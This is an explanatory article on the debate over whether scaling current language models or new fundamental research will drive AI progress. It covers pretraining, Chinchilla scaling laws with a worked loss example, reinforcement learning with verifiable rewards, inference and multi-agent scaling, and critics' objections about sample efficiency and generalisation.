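# Scaling current language models or new fundamental research: the disagreement and its effect on AI research strategy

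## What the disagreement is about

Most of the leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Researchers disagree about how far these models can go. Some expect more computing power and steady engineering to bring them to human-level ability and beyond. Others think the field still lacks at least one major discovery. Both camps include people who built the present systems, and both cite the same short essay in support.

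### How developers make a language model

A language model is a network of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters. Most current models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect text from the internet, books and other sources and split it into short pieces called tokens. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Gradient descent then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help with prediction. Developers use as much text as they can get, so nobody has to plan a curriculum.

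After pretraining, a network continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. At first this mostly meant that people rated answers and the training favoured the ones they liked. Increasingly it means reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task and a program checks the result. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, in the basic procedure, the model may take thousands of steps before it reaches a solution. The score for that solution is then used to train every step that led to it, and the model learns nothing until then.

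This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) gave the example of a model that gets a long proof right one time in a hundred. Training can reward that one success, and the rate can rise to ten in a hundred and later to ninety. The online publication Transformer credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. But most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining, according to the publication's 2026 overview of the field, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

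After training, developers normally freeze the model's parameters and release it. Running it to answer customers takes inference compute, as does letting it reason at length about a problem before it answers. A released model can use whatever is in the conversation or in its notes, but doing so doesn't change its parameters. Current models mostly lack continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after release.

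In this debate, compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations or in money spent on chips. Scaling means improving models with more compute, data or parameters while keeping the method largely the same. Incremental improvement means better data, engineering and tuning within that method. Fundamental research aims at a new architecture, learning rule or training principle, and its benefits are uncertain and may be far off.

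The borders between these are not sharp, so two people can agree on what happened in a laboratory and still disagree about whether it was a discovery. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists search at run time, where a model explores several lines of reasoning before answering, as a paradigm shift, alongside new architectures. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues instead count longer reasoning at run time among the things that a growing supply of compute makes possible.

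### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Somebody who says that scaling is or isn't enough may have any of these claims in mind:

- Compute alone is enough. The present method will get there with more chips and data.
- Steady improvement is enough. The present method will get there with more compute and the usual stream of incremental gains.
- A discovery is missing. No amount of compute and tuning will get there without at least one major new idea.

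The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues collected show how far apart the first two are. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, through better chips and much larger budgets. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute, has added a factor of about three a year. They multiply the trends in hardware, spending and methods and round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", with wide uncertainty. Five years at these rates would multiply raw compute about a thousandfold and effective compute a hundred-thousandfold. The efficiency gains came largely from many small changes, which favours the claim that steady improvement is enough. But these figures only measure how much less compute is needed to reach a known level of performance, so they can't be used to tell whether models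 will ever gain an ability that none has yet.

Patel's 2023 essay, written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, shows why the distinction matters. The sceptic calculated that training a model able to write a scientific paper would take about 10^35 operations and some 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. This was a strong objection to relying on compute alone. The believer answered that reinforcement learning and data generated by the models themselves would fill the gap, and the sceptic replied that nobody had yet shown reinforcement learning to raise a model's underlying abilities. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a central part of training, and the gains that Transformer describes came with it. The sceptic may well have been right about data, but that was a much weaker objection to the claim about steady improvement.

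Few people defend the view that more compute alone will produce human-level AI. Transformer comes fairly close when it argues that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and that language models look increasingly likely to cross "some general intelligence threshold" before any rival does. More often, people argue against the view. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said before leaving the company in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Taken literally, his statement rejects only the view that compute alone is enough, so someone who believes in steady improvement could agree with it.

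Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a position between the other two claims. He says that existing techniques might scale up "with some innovation" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but gives about even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. In May 2026, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported his view that AGI could arrive within four years, and linked it to growing confidence in the industry's technical approach. Genewein and colleagues also leave the matter open. They think the pace of the past decade might continue without major blockers until at least 2030, but that the current paradigm might equally reach its natural limits by then.

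LeCun thinks a discovery is missing, and is working on models that learn how the world works from sights and sounds as well as words. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, is pursuing systems that learn from their own experience without imitating human data. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, favors a similar approach.

### Enough for what?

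Whether each of the three claims is true depends on the goal. People in this debate have at least three goals in mind: automating AI research, matching experts in every field, and learning as people do, which means picking up a new job from limited experience and retaining what was learned.

The believer in Patel's 2023 debate needed only models good enough to speed up AI research, because those would help build better models, which would do the rest. Someone with that goal can think both that a discovery is missing and that today's models are enough, because the models might make the discovery. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that scaling need not itself solve continual learning, since a scaled-up model "might invent a way" to solve it. He doubts that this will happen soon.

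Sutskever has the third goal in mind. In the interview with Patel, he said that a human is not an AGI, if AGI means a system that can already do every job. People know rather little and make up for it by learning. Sutskever wants to build a system that resembles a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows no profession but could learn any. A language model could beat experts at their own examinations and still lack this ability to learn.

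Sutton doubts that the goals can be separated so clearly. In a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he found it strange to claim doctoral-level expertise for something whose parameters never change once it is in use. Recent results in mathematics seem to count against this view. Genewein and colleagues' list of results from 2026 includes an AI-built proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Patel had raised a weaker version of the objection in 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, by citing language models' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics means working out the consequences of known rules, whereas the physical world has to be learned by acting in it. If that is correct, success in mathematics is poor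 evidence about fields such as medicine or management, where no program can check the answer. Those who think steady improvement is enough have to show that skill in mathematics carries over to such fields.

### The bitter lesson

Both camps cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that take advantage of computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling price of computation. Over a single research project the supply looks fixed, so researchers improve their systems by building in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first and is satisfying to them, but later it levels off and even hinders progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, search and learning on a much larger scale.

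Sutton drew the pattern from several cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In Go, search and learning from self-play succeeded twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

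This essay appeals to people who favour scaling because language models have simple training objectives and can make use of enormous amounts of compute. But its lesson is about which methods to prefer, and it leaves open whether the field already has the best one. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AI still needs "fancy algorithms", so long as they scale with computation.

Sutton now considers language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They fit it because they opened the way to scaling on a huge range of text. But they also depend on a finite stock of human writing, and Sutton expects that dependence to hold them back eventually, as built-in knowledge held back the early chess programs. Sutton calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and puts their share of intelligence at "20 percent or a quarter", which is a figure of speech, since nobody can measure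 such a share.

Patel pressed Sutton on the obvious compromise of starting from a language model and then letting it learn from experience. Many who favour scaling already expect most future compute to go into that second step. Sutton granted that this could work in principle, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. Sutton's explanation, which he acknowledged was speculation, was that researchers become attached to the human knowledge they start from. So far, the growth of reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models looks more like the compromise than the replacement Sutton expects, but it has lasted only a few years, and the pattern Sutton describes took decades to become clear in chess and Go.

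### Ages of research and of scaling

Sutskever's account of the same history puts the turning point in the present. Sutskever helped to create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and now runs a company that does research without selling a product. In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, in which people tried different ideas and looked for interesting results. GPT-3 and scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute, then gave companies a recipe that they followed from about 2020 to 2025. Sutskever argued that the supply of pretraining data is now reaching its limits, and that compute is already so plentiful that another hundredfold increase would make a difference without transforming everything. Sutskever concluded that the field is back in an age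 of research, "just with big computers", and that what is missing has to do with how poorly models generalise compared with people.

Sutskever also told Patel that current methods would go some distance "and then peter out". Many readers took this as a prediction that progress would stop. On 28 November Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). This makes his position harder to refute, because continued improvement in models no longer counts against it.

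The three ages describe where companies put their effort, and researchers kept developing new methods during the age of scaling. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, appeared in 2024, and Sutskever observed that it was probably not the most compute-intensive project. One can read o1 as proof that ideas mattered all along, or as proof that large laboratories produce ideas in their ordinary work when they need them, in which case no special return to research is necessary.

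### Why the answer matters

A company can use its chips and researchers either to train a larger version of a model it understands or to test new ideas, most of which will fail. If steady improvement is enough, money should go mainly to data centres and to engineers who can run training at great scale. If a discovery is missing, much of that spending buys better versions of a system that will fall short, and the scarce resource is people with unusual ideas and the time to pursue them. Sutskever pointed out that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk investment that they know will get them something for the money, whereas a research budget amounts to telling researchers to go and come up with something. Some companies do both. In an interview with Hannah Fry that Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis described DeepMind's effort as half scaling and half innovation, and bet that AGI will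 take both.

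## What more computing power buys

Extra compute most reliably improves a model's accuracy at predicting text, which researchers measure as loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss for a test text is the average over all its tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, while 37% would result in a loss of about 1. This measure is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

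### The scaling law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably as models grow, over many orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the relationship this form:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

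E is the loss of an ideal predictor. No amount of compute removes it, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know for certain what a stranger likes. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, which would remain even if training were perfect. B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The exponents a and b are each roughly a third, so both terms shrink slowly. Halving the first takes about seven times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about seven times as many tokens.

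Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's team advised putting most of any increase in compute into size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. The industry followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

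Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model trained with the same compute as Gopher but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and needed less compute to run.

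The Chinchilla team attributed its disagreement with Kaplan's team to two of the earlier team's choices. Kaplan's team had used one training schedule for all its models, which made short runs look less effective than they could be, and many of its models were very small. Researchers who later replicated the work attributed the disagreement to other details, such as which parameters Kaplan's team had counted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews these replications and confirms the Chinchilla guidance with its own tests.

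The constants in Chinchilla's published formula were wrong, though. Hoffmann's team estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters in three ways. Two implied about 20 tokens per parameter, but the third, which fits the formula directly, implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from a graph in Hoffmann's paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added a further error. With both problems fixed, the third method also gives about 20.

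That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now train smaller models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different way of combining model size and data, which predicts the loss of larger runs better in most of the paper's comparisons.

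### A worked example

The corrected fit is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies it to Chinchilla, and then to a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^23 operations | 5.9 × 10^25 operations |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
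| Penalty for finite size | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| Penalty for finite text | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.886 |

A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only 4.4%, but it cuts the part that training can affect by 56%, from 0.157 to 0.069. Another hundredfold increase would cut what remains of that part by 56% again, lowering the total by just 0.039. Each step takes a hundred times as much compute as the last and removes less than half as much loss.

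The larger budget in the table is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, roughly estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train and Claude Opus 4 about 1.5 × 10^26. The prediction is less certain, because Hoffmann's team fitted its curves to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and a 700-billion-parameter model is far outside that range.

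Measured results also show diminishing returns. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic trained models at four computing budgets, each about ten times the one before, and measured how well they predicted private code. The loss fell from 0.246 bits per byte to 0.222, then 0.202, then 0.194, which are reductions of about 10%, 9% and 4%. These losses can't be compared with those in the table because of the unit.

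### From loss to ability

A fall in loss from 1.974 to 1.886 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. If the improvement were spread evenly over all text, few users would notice it.

The improvement need not be spread evenly across tokens. Most tokens are easy, and a model a hundredth of the size already predicts them well. If the whole improvement fell on one token in twenty, the probability of predicting those tokens correctly would rise almost sixfold, for example from 10% to 58%. If those tokens were the decisive steps in calculations or computer programs, a model that usually failed would now usually succeed. Long tasks magnify such changes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without error 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so 90% of the time. The scaling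 law gives only the average improvement, so developers can't use it to predict which tokens will improve most.

In OpenAI's own figures, a small fall in loss appears to have had large effects. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the losses of its base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. On a test set of OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7, and argues that reinforcement learning and the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining.

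The timing doesn't fit this argument very well. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the same data for the evaluation group METR and found that loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. During the slow years, reasoning models arrived and models got much better at coding, so ability rose a great deal while loss hardly moved. When loss began to fall seven times faster, two indices of overall capability stayed on their previous trends. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

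Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not account for reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore use a scaling law to decide whether a training run is worth its price, but the law is much less useful for deciding between the camps. Someone who thinks a discovery is missing can accept every point on the curve and still doubt that a lower loss will ever let a model learn from experience and retain what it learns.

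### The limit on human-written text

If model size and training text should grow in proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so two such increases would require 140 trillion. Epoch AI has projected that developers will exhaust the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, according to the Longterm Wiki. Sutskever had this limit in mind when he said that the age of scaling was ending.

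According to the formula, if the supply of text stopped at 14 trillion tokens, the text penalty in the table would stay at 0.032 however large the model became. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.850, compared with 1.886 for the model with 700 billion parameters, so further spending on size would bring little improvement.

However, the formula treats every token as new and equally useful, and developers can get around both conditions by training on the same text several times, choosing better text, or having models write more of it. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that the ideal number of tokens per parameter is lower with better data. Raschka expects some future gains to come from dull decisions such as how much code to include in the mixture. Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem, since the model generates its own attempts and developers only need to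 supply tasks. How far these substitutes can go is uncertain, and the scaling law can't be used to predict it because nobody fitted it to them.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the return of pretraining

In late 2024, news reports claimed that scaling was dead because companies were no longer getting enough from larger pretraining runs. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the release seemed to support these claims, and also cites xAI's Grok 4. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet assessors didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

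GPT-5, released in August 2025, seemed to strengthen the case. Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to extra spending bringing larger gains after pretraining than during it. Until 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much on pretraining as on later training. New techniques for training models to reason then made the later training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million could give equal performance on top of a base model that cost only $20 million.

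OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 or an even larger model, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning at that size needs many expensive experiments and a large supply of good tasks, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. "Less compute" refers only to the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

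GPT-5 is good evidence against the view that compute alone is enough, since a better method improved results more than a larger compute budget did. It is weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working, because most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. By the corrected fit, a threefold increase removes less than a fifth of the reducible loss, so users should not have expected much improvement. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that o1, o3 and GPT-5 were all built on base models from the time of GPT-4o, released in May 2024. OpenAI has never confirmed this, according to *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If SemiAnalysis is right, nearly two years of OpenAI's progress came from further training of similar base models.

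Pretraining then recovered in 2026. The faster fall in loss that METR measured began around February. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" in its announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* reports that the largest training runs in Epoch AI's database kept growing exponentially up to August 2026.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's recovery came from more compute or from better methods. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, but Raschka would like to see it plotted against compute. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), offers what may be the simplest account in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and had plenty of spare chips to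 train larger versions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks that a very large part of the speed-up in AI research comes from more efficient use of compute. On either account, the doubters of 2025 were wrong to think that pretraining was exhausted, but the recovery doesn't show that more chips alone would have been enough.

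### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

While pretraining stood still, developers found two other things to scale. One was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works in a loop of four steps:

1. Developers collect tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or pieces of software that must pass certain tests.
2. The model makes several attempts at a task, say sixteen. Each may run to thousands of tokens, and because the model chooses its tokens partly at random, the attempts differ.
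3. The program checks each attempt and gives it a score, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. Gradient descent makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

In a common version of the fourth step, the size of the change depends on how far an attempt's score is from the average. If four attempts out of sixteen succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all sixteen fail or all sixteen succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Tasks therefore have to be difficult but not hopeless for the model. A better base model can sometimes succeed at harder tasks and so learn from them, which is one reason pretraining and reinforcement learning add to each other's value.

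Reinforcement learning provides little information for the computing power it uses. In pretraining, every token gives the network something to correct, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens to receive a single score of 1 or 0. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

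Reinforcement learning nevertheless had large effects. A comment from November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) compares companies' progress on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The comment suggests that Anthropic's rate rose later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, whereas many people attribute the change to AI agents helping with its research. If the comment is right, the technique gave each company one lasting increase in its rate of improvement, and nobody should expect another doubling from it.

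### Longer reasoning and many agents

Developers can also scale inference compute. A model that reasons before it answers writes out intermediate steps, tries different cases, drops the ones that fail and builds on the rest. Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, said in a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*) that on practically any reasoning benchmark, performance rises with the time a model spends thinking. He compared this to giving a student five hours for an exam instead of five minutes.

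Reinforcement learning made much of this possible. Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the ordinary model it probably came from. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. But it could make productive use of about thirty times as many tokens, which accounted for most of its advantage.

A single line of reasoning eventually takes too long to be practical, so many copies of the model can work in parallel instead. Brown considers this less efficient per token because no single agent has the whole problem in view, but it is much faster. The OpenAI system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. One agent working at the same speed would have needed a hundred years.

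Agents can also try several strategies at once, which helps when nobody can foresee all the steps of a solution. This uses a lot of compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's multi-agent research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as a simple chat.

It is less clear how well this works beyond mathematics. Brown admitted that the science of scaling to thousands of agents is not very good yet. At the coding company Cursor, a large group of agents built a web browser from scratch. Lin calls it a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. A program can check whether a mathematical proof is valid, but no single test can check the thousands of small ways a browser has to satisfy its users.

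### How much a tenfold increase buys

Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare the two newer kinds of scaling, which add compute to reinforcement learning or to reasoning at inference. OpenAI published the charts when it launched o1. They show how the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, changed as each kind of compute increased about a hundredfold. More inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. The next model, o3, followed the same trend. Its score on a version of the test rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

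| Tenfold increase in | Approximate gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute, split evenly between size and text | Reducible loss falls by a third | Corrected fit of Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning compute | 15 percentage points on AIME | OpenAI charts that Ord analysed |
| Inference compute | 30 percentage points on AIME | OpenAI charts that Ord analysed |

The first row uses different units from the others, and they can't be converted exactly. The percentages also apply only to the steep middle of the curve, since a score can't rise above 100%.

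OpenAI used to multiply pretraining compute by about a hundred for each new generation of GPT models. Ord estimates how much more inference or reinforcement learning compute would produce the same improvement. Earlier studies suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

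Such increases were affordable at first because spending on reinforcement learning started low. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, multiplying it by ten multiplies the total by 5.5. In July 2025, xAI indicated that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord estimates that the first millionfold increase in reinforcement learning no more than doubled total training costs, whereas the next would multiply them by a million and use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

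In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from this source. After that, most gains would have to come from inference, which companies must pay for each time someone uses the model. Ord also argues that more inference gives a model longer to work on a problem but doesn't make it more intelligent, so the field may be losing its ability to turn compute into intelligence. Progress in 2025 was compatible with this view. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps, despite big increases in reinforcement learning.

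Critics can dispute several parts of this argument. The figure of a million rests on a chain of rough comparisons, which Ord calls an educated guess, and the training curves come from a single company and a single kind of test. The argument also depends on the method staying the same. Companies have no reason to run an inefficient procedure a million times if they can find a better one, and research on such procedures had barely begun. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that simple methods reach hard limits on performance, while a carefully chosen recipe improves predictably with compute. Ord's slope therefore describes OpenAI's early recipes, and better ones may have a different slope.

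The cost of inference also matters less for some purposes than for others. A company that answers a billion questions a day can't afford thirty times as many tokens for each, but a proof or a new drug has to be found only once. An expensive method that works may therefore be enough for someone who wants to automate research.

Base models improved faster in 2026 than at any time since GPT-4, which has weakened Ord's argument more than anything else has. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled, leaving reinforcement learning and inference as the only options. Pachocki agrees with Ord that reasoning at length does not lower a model's loss, but takes this as a reason to keep improving the base model. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but OpenAI credits several kinds of training for the model, so it is unclear from the score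 how much reinforcement learning contributed. Ord's arithmetic is still a good reason not to expect reinforcement learning alone to sustain progress.

### When a new idea counts as scaling

Everything that developers now scale began as a research idea. Chinchilla was a better way to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Reasoning models combined language models with reinforcement learning, a technique decades older than they are. Teams of agents needed a way to divide a problem and share the results. Developers then used more compute on each idea, and within a year or two companies were calling it scaling.

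Both camps can therefore cite this history, as they do with o1. Those who think steady improvement is enough point out that none of these ideas required a theory of intelligence or a replacement for the transformer. The other camp, which thinks a discovery is missing, answers that companies may not find the next idea when they need it.

The people closest to the work describe the same improvement differently. The drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026 reflects "mundane human effort research progress", according to gw. Pachocki writes that a similar avalanche of "fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027.

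A rule for separating incremental ideas from fundamental ones would not necessarily settle the disagreement. An idea might count as incremental if it improves the return on something developers already scale, and as fundamental if it gives them something new to scale. Chinchilla would then be incremental and reasoning models fundamental, but a believer in steady improvement could accept that rule and still see no need for a special return to research. Either side could also cite Epoch AI's illustration of GPT-5's economics, in which a new technique saved about $180 million of pretraining, but only because there was already a $20 million base model to apply it to.

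## What critics say current models cannot do

Critics who think a fundamental discovery is still needed point to things that models do badly even after years of scaling. The four they mention most often are learning from few examples, learning on the job, keeping a coherent picture of the world, and having new ideas. Critics formed these objections when models were much weaker, and some remain more accurate than others.

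### Learning from few examples

Sutskever told Patel that the most fundamental problem with current models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel divided this into two problems, that models have lower sample efficiency, meaning they improve less from each example, and that they are harder to teach than people even when examples are plentiful. An experienced researcher can teach a new colleague a way of thinking by talking to them and showing them some code, without anyone having to write a program that scores every attempt.

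Language models train on far more text than people encounter. If a child hears and reads 20,000 words a day, they will have taken in about 110 million by the age of 15. Chinchilla's training text came to roughly a trillion words, almost 10,000 times as many. Sutskever grants that the teenager knows far less than the model, but says the teenager knows it more deeply and doesn't make some of the mistakes that models make.

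Transformer makes a similar comparison for driving. Its writer qualified for a licence in Florida after 50 supervised hours, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. This ratio exaggerates how much practice the cars needed, because the fleet kept adding miles long after it had learned to drive. Waymo's system is also not a language model, so the example is better evidence about neural networks in general than about the models in this debate.

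Sutskever illustrates models' poor generalisation with two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The second practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever compares models to a more extreme version of the first student, because companies collect every contest problem they can find, generate variations and train models on all of them.

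This might explain why a model that excels at programming contests can fail at ordinary work. In Sutskever's example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. Sutskever also suspects another cause, which is that company researchers who want good scores at release may choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

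The two explanations call for different remedies. If the tasks are too narrow, a company can add broader ones, which is incremental work. If models would generalise poorly from any set of tasks, they need a better way of learning. The analogy can't show how much each problem contributes, because it is based on the assumption that the second student has a talent the first one lacks.

One reply is that comparing models with people is unfair because a newborn starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Sutskever accepts this for sight, hearing and movement. He remembers being able to recognise cars at five, probably well enough to drive, after seeing little beyond his parents' house. But people also learn algebra and programming quickly and reliably, although our ancestors did neither. He concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

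That conclusion is uncertain, because mathematics and programming may draw on much older abilities such as language, planning and spatial reasoning. Marblestone told Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world". An instinct for recognizing faces, for example, would do little to help an AI system predict how proteins fold.

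The evolutionary reply explains where the human advantage in learning came from, but models still lack that advantage. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store what a model learns from trillions of tokens. Much of what people inherit must therefore be a good way of learning, which Sutskever thinks is missing from models.

Defenders of current methods can answer that pretraining plays the role for models that evolution played for humans. On this view, a fair comparison with human learning starts after pretraining, when a model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Sutskever sees some similarity but suspects that evolution has an advantage. He described a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made terrible financial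 decisions.

Sutskever compares emotions to a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. A model with a good value function could likewise learn after a thousand steps that an approach was unpromising, long before it had an answer for a program to check. Sutskever is not sure that pretraining can give a model as robust a sense of its progress as people have. But he thinks a model without a value function can learn everything that a model with one can, only more slowly.

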